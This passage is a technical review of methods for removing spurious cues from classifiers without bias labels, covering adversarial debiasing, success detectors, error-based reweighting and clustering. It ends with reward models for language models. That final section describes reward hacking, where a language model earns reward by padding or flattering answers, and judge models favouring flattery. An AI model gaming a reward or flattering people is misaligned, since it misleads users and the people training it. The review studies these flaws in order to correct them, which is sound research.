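A sigmoid turns each score into a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by the sum over the vocabulary gives p(w|y), a probability for each word in each class. For a document x with the words w₁ to wₖ, the pseudo-label is

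p(y|x) ∝ p(y) · p(w₁|y) · … · p(wₖ|y)

rescaled so that the classes sum to 1. If the classes are equally common, p(y) drops out.

This example uses invented counts for two classes, Swedish and Polish writers, with 96 words of text from each, a vocabulary of four words, and a prior count of 1 per word.

| Word | Count, Swedish | Count, Polish | Score for Swedish | Sigmoid, Swedish | Word probability, Swedish | Word probability, Polish |
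|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sweden | 19 | 4 | 1.56 | 0.826 | 0.413 | 0.087 |
| poland | 4 | 19 | −1.56 | 0.174 | 0.087 | 0.413 |
| the | 44 | 29 | 0.65 | 0.656 | 0.328 | 0.172 |
| we | 29 | 44 | −0.65 | 0.344 | 0.172 | 0.328 |

Suppose a Swede writes a text that contains "the" twice, "poland" once and no other words from this vocabulary. The product is 0.328² · 0.087 = 0.0094 for Swedish and 0.172² · 0.413 = 0.0122 for Polish, so the pseudo-label is 43% Swedish and 57% Polish. An adversary trained on this target learns to detect the mention of Poland, as intended.

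The pseudo-label does not, however, separate topic from style. Without "poland", it would be 78% Swedish from "the" alone. Polish has no articles, so Poles may well leave out "the" more often, and if so, the frequency of "the" is a trace of the native language that the task head should use.

Frequent words may count for even more than in this example. The last step in the method of Monroe and colleagues is to divide each score by its standard error, which is about √(1/(c + α) + 1/(c′ + α)) according to the online notes *Weighted log odds ratio*. Kumar and colleagues do not say whether they did this. In the example, this step would raise the score of "sweden" from 1.56 to 3.12 and that of "the" from 0.65 to 2.74. The text would then count as 91% Swedish despite the mention of Poland.

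Kumar and colleagues compared this target with one from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which finds topics from words that occur together in documents, without using the task labels. They set LDA to find 50 topics and used each document's mixture of topics as the bias target.

### Alternating training and a pool of adversaries

The training procedure first trains the encoder and the task head without an adversary until they converge. It then repeats two phases:

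1. With the encoder fixed, a new adversary learns to predict the pseudo-label from the embedding.
2. With the adversaries fixed, the encoder and the task head learn to predict the native language while making an adversary's output uniform, which means giving every class the same probability.

In the second phase the loss is T − (1/K)·Σ log qⱼ, where K is the number of classes and qⱼ is the adversary's probability for class j. The second term is lowest when every qⱼ is 1/K, so, like the term that Kim and colleagues added, it does not reward the encoder for making the adversary confidently wrong.

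At first Kumar and colleagues used a single adversary and retrained it in each round. Its output became uniform by the end of each round's second phase, but in the next round it again learned to predict the pseudo-label accurately. The encoder had only changed how it encoded the topics, and the most salient words were still the same.

The method keeps every past adversary and chooses one at random for each step of the second phase. Otherwise, the encoder could put topic information back into a part of the embedding where only an earlier adversary had learned to detect it. The adversaries differ without a penalty for overlap because each one learns from an encoder that has already adapted to the earlier ones.

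### Results on essays and Reddit posts

The first dataset contained essays by applicants to American universities from eleven language backgrounds. The essays answered eight prompts. Kumar and colleagues held out the essays for each prompt in turn from the training data and used them as the out-of-distribution test. Random guessing among the eleven languages would give 9% accuracy.

| Training | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
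|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 62.0% | 58.3% |
| Logistic regression on style features | 55.3% | 50.9% |
| Gradient reversal, log-odds target | 12.7% | 13.6% |
| Alternating training, LDA topics | 59.1% | 50.1% |
| Alternating training, log-odds target | 61.9% | 60.4% |

Alternating training with the log-odds target gained 2.1 points on new prompts and lost almost nothing on familiar ones. This is weak evidence of debiasing, because the network without an adversary lost only 3.7 points on a new prompt, which left little to gain. The paper reports a test set of 1,100 essays per language, but this is probably the total, since there were only 1,000 per language for training. An accuracy of 60% on 1,100 essays has a standard error of 1.5 points.

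The poor result with LDA is surprising because the topics found in these essays should largely match the prompts, so removing them ought to have helped on a new prompt. Kumar and colleagues had warned that LDA topics miss some topical information and can capture real traces of the native language.

The results were worse on Reddit, where topics revealed much more about the writer's native language. The last two columns of the table below give accuracy after masking the top 20 words for each language in the test posts.

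| Training | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | In-distribution, masked | Out-of-distribution, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 52.5% | 25.7% | 32.8% | 21.0% |
| No adversary, trained on masked posts | – | – | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| Gradient reversal, log-odds target | 22.5% | 15.7% | – | – |
| Alternating training, LDA topics | 46.2% | 21.9% | – | – |
| Alternating training, log-odds target | 48.8% | 22.9% | 38.7% | 21.6% |

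Masking the listed words lowered the debiased network's in-distribution accuracy by 10 points and the ordinary network's by 20, so the debiased network relied on those words about half as much. But it did not generalise better. On posts from other forums, it was 2.8 points less accurate than the network without an adversary, a comparison that Kumar and colleagues do not discuss. Country names were a weaker cue outside the European forums, but they evidently still helped, since masking them also lowered the ordinary network's accuracy there.

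The words that received the most attention changed from country names to words such as "the", "in" and "of". A second, gradient-based measure still ranked "greece", "romania" and "finland" among the most important words. Kumar and colleagues did not train a new probe on the final embeddings, so the amount of remaining leakage is unknown.

### Was the target too continuous?

Kumar and colleagues attribute the collapse under gradient reversal to unstable optimisation. They say reversal works for categorical targets, such as a binary gender label, but not for continuous ones, such as a distribution over topics.

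The target may not have been very continuous. An essay has about 350 words, and the pseudo-label multiplies a probability for each of them. If every word favours one language over another by only 2%, the odds between the two languages are about 1,000 to 1. If the formula was used as written, most essays therefore got a pseudo-label close to a single category.

Gradient reversal can also be unstable with binary targets. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares adversarial debiasing with a statistical penalty on census data, with gender as the target. Accuracy was 81.6% (standard deviation 1.3 points) with adversarial training and 83.0% (0.5) with the penalty. The gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions was 16.3 points (standard deviation 7.5) with adversarial training and 2.1 points (0.9) with the penalty. The paper attributes the larger variation in accuracy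 to the difficulty of optimising adversarial objectives.

Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, explain that the encoder and the adversary push the same loss in opposite directions, so their weights can circle a solution without reaching it. They prove that gradient descent may fail to converge near a solution unless the learning rate stays below a certain limit.

The limit on the learning rate can be very low. Suppose the encoder has one weight u, the adversary has one weight v, and the adversary's loss is −u·v. At learning rate μ, the adversary lowers this loss by adding μu to v, and the encoder raises it by subtracting μv from u. Both weights should settle at 0, but every step multiplies their squared distance from 0 by 1 + μ², so they spiral outwards. If each weight also has a pull towards 0 of strength 0.1, the weights converge only if μ is below 0.2. Without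 the adversarial loss, they would converge at any rate below 20. Acuna and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a more accurate numerical solver, which tolerates higher learning rates, and gained up to 3.5% in less than half the training iterations.

Another problem is that the gradient is weak when the adversary is confident and correct. In an appendix to *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) observe that the encoder most needs to change the embeddings that are easiest to classify, which therefore produce the smallest gradients. For a two-valued target, the table shows how strongly each method pushes the adversary's output, before the sigmoid, away from the correct value. Negative numbers mean the method pushes the output towards the correct value.

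| Adversary's probability for the correct value | Gradient reversal, λ = 1 | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.49 |

In *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017) point out that training the encoder on swapped labels, which also remedies weak gradients, can make the encoder and the adversary oscillate. A uniform target avoids both problems.

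The collapse must have come from the lower half of the table, where the adversary is wrong and the reversed gradient is large. Small gradients cannot explain it, because an encoder that receives almost no reversed gradient trains as if there were no adversary, and its accuracy would have stayed near 62%.

The encoder can gain more from misleading the adversary than from doing its task, because the adversary's loss has no upper limit, whether the target is a category or a distribution. Kumar and colleagues multiply the adversary's loss by λ = 0.2. With eleven languages, going from guessing to perfect classification lowers the task loss by log 11, or 2.4, per essay. If the adversary gives the correct class a probability of one in a million, its loss is 13.8, and 0.2 times that is 2.8. Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*,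 point out the same flaw in squared error, the usual loss for continuous targets. An encoder can raise it indefinitely by shifting all the predictions, which leaves them just as correlated with the bias. They use the squared correlation instead, which stays between 0 and 1.

### Was the target too close to the task label?

The pseudo-label is computed in almost the same way as a naive Bayes prediction, which suggests a second explanation that Kumar and colleagues do not consider. Naive Bayes multiplies the probabilities of a document's words in each class. With two classes that have the same normalising sum, as in the example, the ratio between a word's two probabilities in the pseudo-label is exactly the exponential of its log-odds score. For words that make up a small share of the text, this is nearly the ratio that naive Bayes would use. With more classes the match is looser, because the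 sigmoid limits how much a word can count in favour of a class.

So the adversary was learning to predict roughly what a simple classifier for the native language would answer. Kumar and colleagues cite one, a linear classifier based on character sequences, words and grammatical features, that identified the native language in 85.2% of these essays. An embedding with no information about the pseudo-label would therefore have lost most of its information about the native language. Adeli and colleagues call it "an impossible task" to make features fully independent of a bias that is tied to the label and still predict the label accurately.

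This is an inference from the formula, and two facts suggest it is not a complete explanation. First, with λ = 0.2, the embedding need not be fully independent of the bias target. With optimal heads, the encoder minimises H(y|z) − 0.2·H(b|z). If the bias target b were identical to the label y, this would be 0.8·H(y|z), which is lowest when the embedding retains the label information. The ideal encoder would discard a feature only if it carried five times as much information about the pseudo-label as about the native language. Second, alternating training used the same target and still had an accuracy of 61.9%.

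To keep this accuracy, alternating training must have left information about the pseudo-label in the embedding. Its loss allows this. If the target is again identical to the label, with eleven equally common classes and optimal heads, the sum of the two loss terms is lowest for an embedding that identifies the right language about 74% of the time.

Both explanations probably apply: unbounded loss and simultaneous training drove the encoder to increase the adversary's errors, and because the targets overlapped, this disrupted the features the task head needed. The same instability might have done less harm with an unrelated target.

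The experiments cannot confirm this, because alternating training differs from gradient reversal in four ways: it first trains the encoder without an adversary, then alternates between updating the two, uses a uniform target and keeps a pool of adversaries. These choices can be made separately. For example, the adversarial baseline in *DISCO* (2025) alternates updates but still trains the encoder on the negative gradient. A uniform target is also not always better, since gradient reversal generally outperformed it in *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and needed only one pass per step.

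The most informative missing test is gradient reversal with LDA topics, which are also continuous but do not come from the task labels. If reversal collapsed with them too, overlap with the task labels would be a poor explanation for the collapse. Another test would replace each pseudo-label with its most likely class, which removes the continuity but keeps the overlap.

Training the adversary only on examples that share a task label, as Adeli and colleagues propose, would avoid the overlap. Among Swedish writers, the adversary would learn to distinguish posts that look typically Swedish from those that do not, and the encoder would remove that difference. An embedding that contained only the native language would give the adversary no useful information, so the two goals would no longer conflict.

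### Individuals as the bias target

Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, reused the log-odds pseudo-label and the alternating training to find comments that treat women differently. They trained a network to predict whether a Facebook comment was addressed to a man or a woman, but the network could instead recognise the person. For example, most comments to tennis players in the data went to women, so "tennis" predicted a female addressee. Field and Tsvetkov therefore calculated the log-odds scores for each addressee instead of each gender, and the adversary predicted a distribution over individuals.

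Field and Tsvetkov tested the network on comments to people who were not in the training data. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.1% for actors, athletes and other public figures, and from 73.2% to 77.1% for politicians. Always choosing the more common gender would have scored 64.1% and 82%, respectively. For politicians, the F1 score for recognising comments to women fell from 23.2 to 17.4, so the higher accuracy came partly from predicting "man" more often. The results were more consistent when they first balanced the posts that the comments replied to: the adversary then raised accuracy by 3.7 points for public figures and 4.7 for politicians, without lowering either F1 score.

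Choosing individuals as the target reduces the overlap with the task label but does not remove it. Each person in the data has one gender, so adding up the pseudo-label's probabilities for all the women gives a prediction of the addressee's gender. An embedding that contained no information about these probabilities would therefore contain none about that prediction. In practice, training again removed only some of this information, and names of American states still influenced the network's predictions on the training comments.

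## The model's own errors as the bias target

The log-odds pseudo-label needs no bias annotation, but it still relies on the assumption that the cue lies in single words associated with one class. *MABR* (multilayer adversarial bias removal; Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) does not need this assumption. Its bias target depends only on whether the model gets an example right and whether a second predictor can predict this. The method narrowed the gaps between groups without using race or gender labels, and accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.6 points. It is less clear whether it did so by removing a spurious cue.

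### A detector and an adversary at every layer

The method builds on the success detector, which Orgad and Belinkov introduced in *BLIND* (2022). The detector is a small classifier that predicts from an example's embedding, without access to the task label, whether the task head will answer correctly. Orgad and Belinkov argue that if the detector can predict this, the model is probably relying on some simple feature as a shortcut. They cite a claim by Matt Gardner and colleagues that every correlation between a simple feature and the label is spurious in complex language tasks.

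Yin and colleagues attach one detector to each layer of the encoder. Each detector predicts a probability of success, d. Its loss D is the cross-entropy of this prediction, and the gradient of D does not reach the encoder.

Each layer also has an adversary, and the detector supplies its bias target m. An example counts as biased (m = 1) if d is above a threshold τ or if the model's answer is wrong; otherwise m = 0. Yin and colleagues include the errors because the detector mostly finds easy cases, while errors are often concentrated in groups where a spurious correlation fails. The adversary's loss A is the cross-entropy for predicting m.

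The program minimises the task loss T plus the sums of D and A over all layers, with a gradient reversal layer (λ = 1) in front of each adversary. Each reversed gradient passes through all the layers below its adversary, so the first layer of a 12-layer encoder receives twelve reversed gradients, while the last layer receives one.

Training has two phases:

1. For one pass through the data, the model and the detectors learn without adversaries.
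2. In the remaining passes, the program recomputes m for every batch and trains all the parts together.

Yin and colleagues set τ so that about 30% of the examples fall outside it after the first phase. They train for as many passes as they can while keeping task accuracy at at least 98% of their best.

Suppose τ is 0.7. A tweet that the model classifies correctly counts as biased if its detector score is 0.95, but not if it is 0.6. A tweet that the model misclassifies counts as biased whatever its score. The adversary therefore learns to separate correctly classified tweets with low detector scores from all other tweets, which initially make up at least 70% of the examples.

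### Results on tweets and biographies

Yin and colleagues tested the method on predicting sentiment from the tweets with race labels and occupation from 400,000 online biographies. For the biographies, the protected attribute is gender, and the input omits the first sentence, which names the occupation.

The comparison includes Just Train Twice (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), which trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's errors. Two further variants combine Just Train Twice with MABR. One trains adversaries on the errors that Just Train Twice finds, and the other uses MABR's detection but reweights examples instead of reversing gradients.

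Each cell gives the task accuracy, followed by the true-positive-rate gap in points. The gap is the root mean square over the classes.

| Training | Tweets, BERT | Tweets, RoBERTa | Biographies, BERT | Biographies, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 77.1%, 24.3 | 77.9%, 26.1 | 86.9%, 13.5 | 86.3%, 13.2 |
| BLIND | 75.9%, 20.2 | 74.1%, 21.3 | 82.6%, 13.6 | 83.9%, 12.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 76.2%, 19.1 | 75.3%, 18.5 | 84.9%, 13.2 | 84.4%, 13.9 |
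| MABR | 76.6%, 13.7 | 76.3%, 12.6 | 85.7%, 10.1 | 85.2%, 10.9 |
| MABR without multilayer detection | 76.8%, 14.5 | 76.2%, 16.2 | 85.9%, 12.8 | 85.3%, 12.1 |
| MABR without the errors | 76.8%, 13.9 | 76.3%, 14.2 | 85.8%, 11.9 | 85.3%, 11.4 |
| Errors from Just Train Twice, adversaries | 76.8%, 17.3 | 76.3%, 16.9 | 85.5%, 12.9 | 85.0%, 13.3 |
| MABR's detection, reweighting | 76.6%, 16.8 | 76.2%, 16.0 | 85.6%, 13.1 | 85.1%, 13.7 |

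MABR roughly halved the gap on the tweets and cut it by about a fifth on the biographies. R-LACE, which uses race labels, left nearly the same gap on the tweets with BERT (14.0 points), but its accuracy was 73.9%.

The two combined variants show that both steps matter. Replacing MABR's detection widened the gap by 2.4 to 4.3 points, and replacing gradient reversal with reweighting widened it by 2.8 to 3.4. The second comparison is harder to interpret because the paper does not specify which examples the variant upweights. BLIND gives less weight to predictable successes, so a variant that gave them more weight would be a weak baseline.

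The comparison with other methods on the biographies needs more caution. Yin and colleagues also report sufficiency, a measure of whether a prediction means the same for both genders. For BERT, all five of their values for untreated and competing models equal those in *BLIND* to three decimals, although the standard deviations between runs in *BLIND* ranged from 0.07 to 0.47. The five RoBERTa values are within 0.003 of *BLIND*'s values for DeBERTa, the model that Yin and colleagues name in their description of the experiments. These baseline values therefore probably come from *BLIND*, and it is uncertain which model the RoBERTa columns describe. The comparisons between MABR and its own variants are more reliable.

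### What a success detector detects

A model's success on an example can be predictable for good reasons. A tweet that contains "I love this" is easy to classify because "love" expresses a positive sentiment. The task head's confidence also indicates how easy an example is. If its probabilities are accurate, an answer given 95% is much more likely to be right than one given 55%, and anyone with the embedding can compute this. An encoder can hide predictable success completely only by making the task head equally confident about every example. MABR's adversaries therefore penalise differences in confidence, whether they come from the writer's dialect or from the word "love".

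The bias target can also miss a real cue. Suppose that 10% of the animals in the example of bright dogs and dark cats break the pattern, and that the model classifies only by brightness. It then gets only those exceptions wrong. If the embedding also contains shape, the detector can predict whether each answer is right. Every photograph then has m = 1, because the target counts both predictable correct answers and errors as biased. The adversary therefore has nothing to learn, and the encoder can keep brightness.

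Leaving out the errors helps only partly. The bias target m then indicates whether brightness and species agree. They agree for 90% of the animals at each brightness level and 90% of each species, so neither feature alone is informative about m. The encoder can therefore deprive the adversary of information about m by discarding either feature, and only the task loss favours keeping shape.

Real data also contain correct answers that the detector scores as doubtful, so the example exaggerates the problem. In the experiments, counting errors as biased narrowed the gap by 0.2 to 1.8 points. But the example shows that MABR can work as designed and still leave a cue in place.

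The detectors may be weak. With BERT on the tweets, all of them were more than 79% accurate before adversarial training and more than 76% accurate afterwards. Yin and colleagues regard this as evidence that the detectors can predict the model's success. But the model classified about 77% of tweets correctly, so a detector that always predicted success would also have been about 77% accurate.

Orgad and Belinkov report similar figures. Their detector was 76% accurate on the tweets, where the model was right 76.1% of the time, and 85% accurate on the biographies, where the model was right 82.6% of the time. On the tweets, the detector predicted 94% of the model's successes but only 22% of its failures. Its probabilities were well calibrated, with an average error of 0.03, but a constant guess equal to the success rate would be well calibrated too. The detector may still rank examples usefully,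 as a threshold requires, but neither paper measures this.

The accuracy of the adversaries in MABR's early layers stayed "quite high". Yin and colleagues infer that these layers hold basic features that are less prone to bias. A simpler explanation is again the base rate, since an adversary that always predicts "biased" is right at least 70% of the time. If the adversaries do better than that, the bias target can still be predicted from these layers.

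Removing the detectors and adversaries from layers 1 to 5 also widened the gap on the tweets, from 13.7 to 14.0 points with BERT and from 12.6 to 15.2 with RoBERTa, so the early layers contribute to the result. *Debiasify* (Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, 2024) found that gender was easier to recover with a linear probe from the shallow layers of an image network than from the deep ones. Yin and colleagues did not train new probes for race or gender, so the leakage after MABR is unknown at every layer.

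### Reweighting by predictable success

BLIND uses the success detector without an adversary. Orgad and Belinkov had tried adversarial training first and found it "highly unstable and impractical". Instead, they multiply each example's task loss by

(1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability that the detector gives to the actual outcome, success or failure. With γ = 2, an example whose outcome the detector predicts with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01, and one that it predicts with 50% has a weight of 0.25. The model therefore learns mostly from examples whose outcome is hard to foresee.

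In the BLIND paper's experiments on the tweets, BLIND reduced BERT's true-positive-rate gap from 26.7 to 24.0 points. The same formula with a detector for race reduced it to 12.4 points at almost the same accuracy, so predicting the model's success was a poor substitute for using the race label.

As a control, Orgad and Belinkov also trained the detector on random labels, which should have had no effect on bias. In their full results, the gap with this control was 25.3 points with BERT and 24.3 with DeBERTa, where BLIND gave the same figure. Most of the improvement on this measure may therefore come from the reweighting itself. Other measures favour BLIND more clearly. Sufficiency on the biographies fell from 1.56 to 1.10 with BERT, while the control stayed at 1.60. Race and gender also became harder to extract from the embeddings as γ increased. MABR has no control with random bias targets,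 so it is unclear how much of its gain depends on what the adversaries predict.

### What the errors contain

Errors are a more direct signal than predictable success, because a model that relies on a spurious cue fails where the cue is misleading. Liu and colleagues tested this on four datasets with group labels, where each group is one combination of class label and cue. One of the datasets is Waterbirds, in which 95% of the training photographs show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

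Just Train Twice first trains an ordinary model for a limited number of passes and collects the training examples that it misclassifies. It then trains a second model on data in which each of these examples appears several times. The limit matters because a network trained for long enough memorises the exceptions and stops misclassifying them.

On Waterbirds, the model's errors included 87.5% of the worst group, waterbirds on land, but this group made up 19.1% of all errors. In the other three datasets, the worst group made up 2.2% to 9.4% of the errors. The worst group is therefore much more common among the errors than in the data as a whole, where it makes up about 1%, but most errors come from other groups.

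Many of the other errors are also related to label rarity. Waterbirds on water follow the spurious correlation, but they were 2.4 times as common among the errors as in the training data, probably because only 23% of the birds are waterbirds. Removing these waterbirds from the set of errors lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each error with a random example from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%, so the benefit comes mainly from the mix of groups rather than the individual errors.

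A model's errors can also come from label noise. A sarcastic tweet with a happy emoji, for instance, has the wrong sentiment label. Just Train Twice would repeat such a tweet in the second model's training data, pushing that model to fit the wrong label. MABR does not increase the tweet's weight in the task loss when it counts the tweet as biased, but its adversary still learns a target that mixes noise with bias.

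Liu and colleagues found it better to keep the set of errors fixed than to recompute it often. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with a fixed set, 77.1% when they recomputed it every 10 passes, and 72.1% when they recomputed it every 20. Recomputing it every 30 or 50 passes did no harm. MABR recomputes its bias target for every batch. Yin and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it may be one for gradient reversal, but they did not compare it with a fixed target.

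*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang) uses the model's errors to identify the shortcut more directly. It compares examples from different classes that the model assigns to the same class. If a model labels both a bright dog and a bright cat "dog", the features their embeddings share are probably the shortcut. The method learns a small set of directions that captures these shared features, then retrains the last layer so that the features no longer predict the class. It uses examples held out of training because the model may have memorised its training examples.

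### Clusters and amplified bias

Groups can also be found by clustering the embedding. Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, trained an ordinary network to recognise blond hair and found that men and women with the same hair colour formed separate clusters in its embedding. They therefore divided each class into eight clusters and trained a new network, weighting each cluster by its average loss divided by its size. A cluster of 100 photographs with an average loss of 1 has 50 times the weight of a cluster of 1,000 with an average loss of 0.2.

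For blond hair, weighting clusters by both loss and size raised worst-group accuracy from 41.0% to 82.5%. Weighting by loss alone gave 57.4%, and weighting by size alone gave 76.6%. Size was thus more informative than loss, which is a reason to doubt that errors are the best source for a bias target. A weakness of clusters is that they may reflect legitimate variation within a class, such as different species of waterbird.

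Bayasi and colleagues also start from clusters but remove information instead of reweighting, which makes their method the closest of these to adversarial debiasing. They cluster the embeddings of a shallow layer, then penalize the distance between each cluster's distribution and that of the whole class in a deep layer. This does not require training an adversary. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 2.5 points higher than with Group DRO, a method that uses true group labels and trains on whichever group has the highest loss.

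*Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) trains an image generator on the biased data, which then produces mostly typical images of each class, such as waterbirds on water. The bias amplifier is a classifier trained only on these synthetic images, so it never sees the real exceptions and cannot memorise them. Real training images that the amplifier misclassifies with an unusually high loss count as exceptions, and Group DRO uses this division in place of true labels. A second version uses the amplifier's loss to weight the examples directly.

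The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The studies used different networks and settings, so the rows are comparable only within themselves.

| Source of the groups | Ordinary training | Inferred groups | Group DRO with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors (Liu and colleagues) | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Clusters (Seo and colleagues) | 62.4% | 71.4% | 80.8% |
| Bias amplifier, Group DRO (Ciranni and colleagues) | 62.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
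| Bias amplifier, weights (Ciranni and colleagues) | 62.6% | 91.6% | 91.4% |

The bias amplifier works almost as well as true labels. As with Just Train Twice, a rough division of the images was evidently enough. Ciranni and colleagues report that the amplifier's division was 89% accurate on Waterbirds and 96% on a set of faces. If these figures cover all the training images, counting none of them as exceptions would have been more accurate, at 95% and 99.5%.

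None of these studies trained an adversary on the inferred groups. Clusters would be an obvious bias target, because if the adversary predicted the cluster within a class, its target would not overlap with the task label.

*Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization* (Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues, 2024) does not use groups at all. It pulls the embeddings of each class towards a common centre, so they can hold little information beyond the class. On the biographies, a newly trained probe predicted gender from BERT's embeddings with 67.0% balanced accuracy without debiasing, 61.9% after training with an adversary that had gender labels, and 59.2% with this method. Task accuracy stayed between 84.0% and 84.3%.

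However, low leakage does not guarantee fair decisions here, because the encoder can still use a spurious cue to choose the centre, for instance by placing a bright cat among the dogs. Masoudian and colleagues measured leakage but not the true-positive-rate gap.

### Choosing settings without bias labels

A method that trains without bias labels still has settings, such as λ, γ, the threshold and the length of training, which engineers normally choose by validation accuracy. If the validation data share the training data's correlations, choosing this way favours models that use the spurious cue.

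Liu and colleagues' results show that Just Train Twice, which avoids group labels in training, still needs them for tuning. When they tuned it for worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. When they tuned it for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% and 40.6%, lower than that of ordinary training with well-chosen settings (72.6% and 47.2%).

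BLIND and MABR choose their settings by a rule instead of using these labels. Orgad and Belinkov choose the most aggressive settings that keep accuracy above 95% of the best, and Yin and colleagues choose the longest training that keeps it at 98%. Both rules assume that stronger or longer debiasing reduces bias until accuracy suffers. Orgad and Belinkov found this trend in their experiments, but it failed when gradient reversal was applied to visual question answering, where too strong a reversal made the network use the cue in the opposite direction.

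The percentage is also arbitrary, and it can exclude the best models. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, but a 98% rule would have rejected it on three of them, where its average accuracy was only 96% to 97% of that of ordinary training. Just Train Twice would also have failed the 98% rule on three datasets, and on CelebA, where it kept 92% of ordinary training's average accuracy, it would have failed the 95% rule too. A model that stops using a cue should lose accuracy wherever the cue still works, and the right amount to lose depends on the cue's strength, which is unknown.

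Bias labels are also easy to use by accident. Yin and colleagues cite a criterion that combines accuracy with fairness for choosing how long to train, but computing fairness requires group labels, which they say they did not use for model selection. Ciranni and colleagues use no validation set, but their 90.8% on Waterbirds equals their result with 2,000 synthetic images per class, while the 1,000 they name as their setting gave 89.1%. If they chose between the two by worst-group accuracy, group labels influenced the result.

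One compromise is to label only a small validation set. Just Train Twice still achieved 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it on only 119 labelled examples, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. Orgad and Belinkov also recommend collecting such a set, at least to check whether BLIND has worked.

This compromise depends on finding enough exceptions. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared correction methods for image classifiers when data were scarce and the spurious correlation was very strong, even in the validation data. So few validation images came from the minority groups that choosing models and settings became unreliable. If a group has five images, one changed prediction moves its accuracy by 20 points. They note that earlier evaluations, including the one by Liu and colleagues,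 often used validation data with many more exceptions than a practitioner could expect. The automatic grouping tool they tested did not solve the problem, because it struggled with complex features and severe imbalance.

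## Reward models that favour length or flattery

A spurious cue can do more damage in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier, because engineers go on to train a language model against the reward model's scores. A reward model is a network that gives each response to a prompt a score. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. With r for the score, the usual loss for a pair is

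−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ is the sigmoid. The language model then writes responses, receives scores for them and changes its weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Suppose every pair contains a long and a short response, and people prefer the long one 55% of the time. A reward model that detects nothing but length fits these choices best by scoring long responses 0.2 higher. The human preference is weak, but the language model can now earn 0.2 on every answer by writing more. Researchers call this reward hacking.

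Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, flattery or vagueness. On average, the exaggerated feature had a correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The training data is part of the cause. For example, when only one of two responses contained a list, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. General-purpose language models acting as judges favoured flattery more than the reward models did, choosing the flattering response in 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

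The direction of a bias can also reverse. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct solutions to school maths problems in a concise and a padded version, each paired with a wrong solution. An older model favoured padding. Several newer models, trained on data curated against length bias, penalised padding and chose the wrong solution more often when the correct one was long, so a fixed penalty on length would make them worse.

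### An adversary on the part that the reward head ignores

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, a method that needs no name or label for the cue. It splits the language model's final embedding of a prompt and response into two parts. The reward head receives only the scored part, s, which has 128 numbers. An adversary behind a gradient reversal layer receives only the unscored part, u, which has 512, and is trained to predict which response people preferred. Yang and colleagues call the two parts causal and non-causal factors, but whether those names are accurate depends on what information each part contains after training.

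In CausalRM, the adversary predicts the task label, as in language inference, but from part of the embedding instead of part of the input. In the earlier cases, the adversary received the same embedding as the task head. CausalRM's adversary receives a part that the reward head does not use, so it can influence the reward only indirectly, through the layers that both parts share.

With T for the preference loss and A for the adversary's loss, the objective is

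T + 0.001·K(s) + 0.001·K(u) + 0.001·R − 0.05·A

Each term has its own purpose:

- T trains s to predict people's preferences.
- K(s) is a bottleneck that limits how much s can hold. For each number in s, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance and draws the value at random. K(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and a standard normal one. It is 0 only if the encoder produces the same noise for every response, in which case s contains no information.
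- R is the squared error when a linear layer reconstructs the original embedding from s and u together. It discourages the encoder from leaving u empty.
- A is the same kind of loss as T, but computed from u. Its reversed gradient trains the encoder to keep information about preferences out of u.
- K(u) applies the same penalty as K(s) to u and keeps its values from growing without limit.

The reversal layer itself has a strength of 1, so the encoder receives the adversary's gradient with a total strength of 0.05. The published pseudocode has the same doubled minus sign as the longer paper by Ganin and colleagues, but the text describes the intended roles correctly.

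### Results on maths, length and a planted prefix

The table gives pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. InfoRM is an earlier method with a single bottlenecked embedding and no adversary. The last five rows are versions of CausalRM without one or two of its terms.

| Reward model | Maths, in-distribution | Maths, out-of-distribution | Prefix test, in-distribution | Prefix test, out-of-distribution |
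|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| Without adversary | 67.0% | 81.5% | 67.3% | 57.2% |
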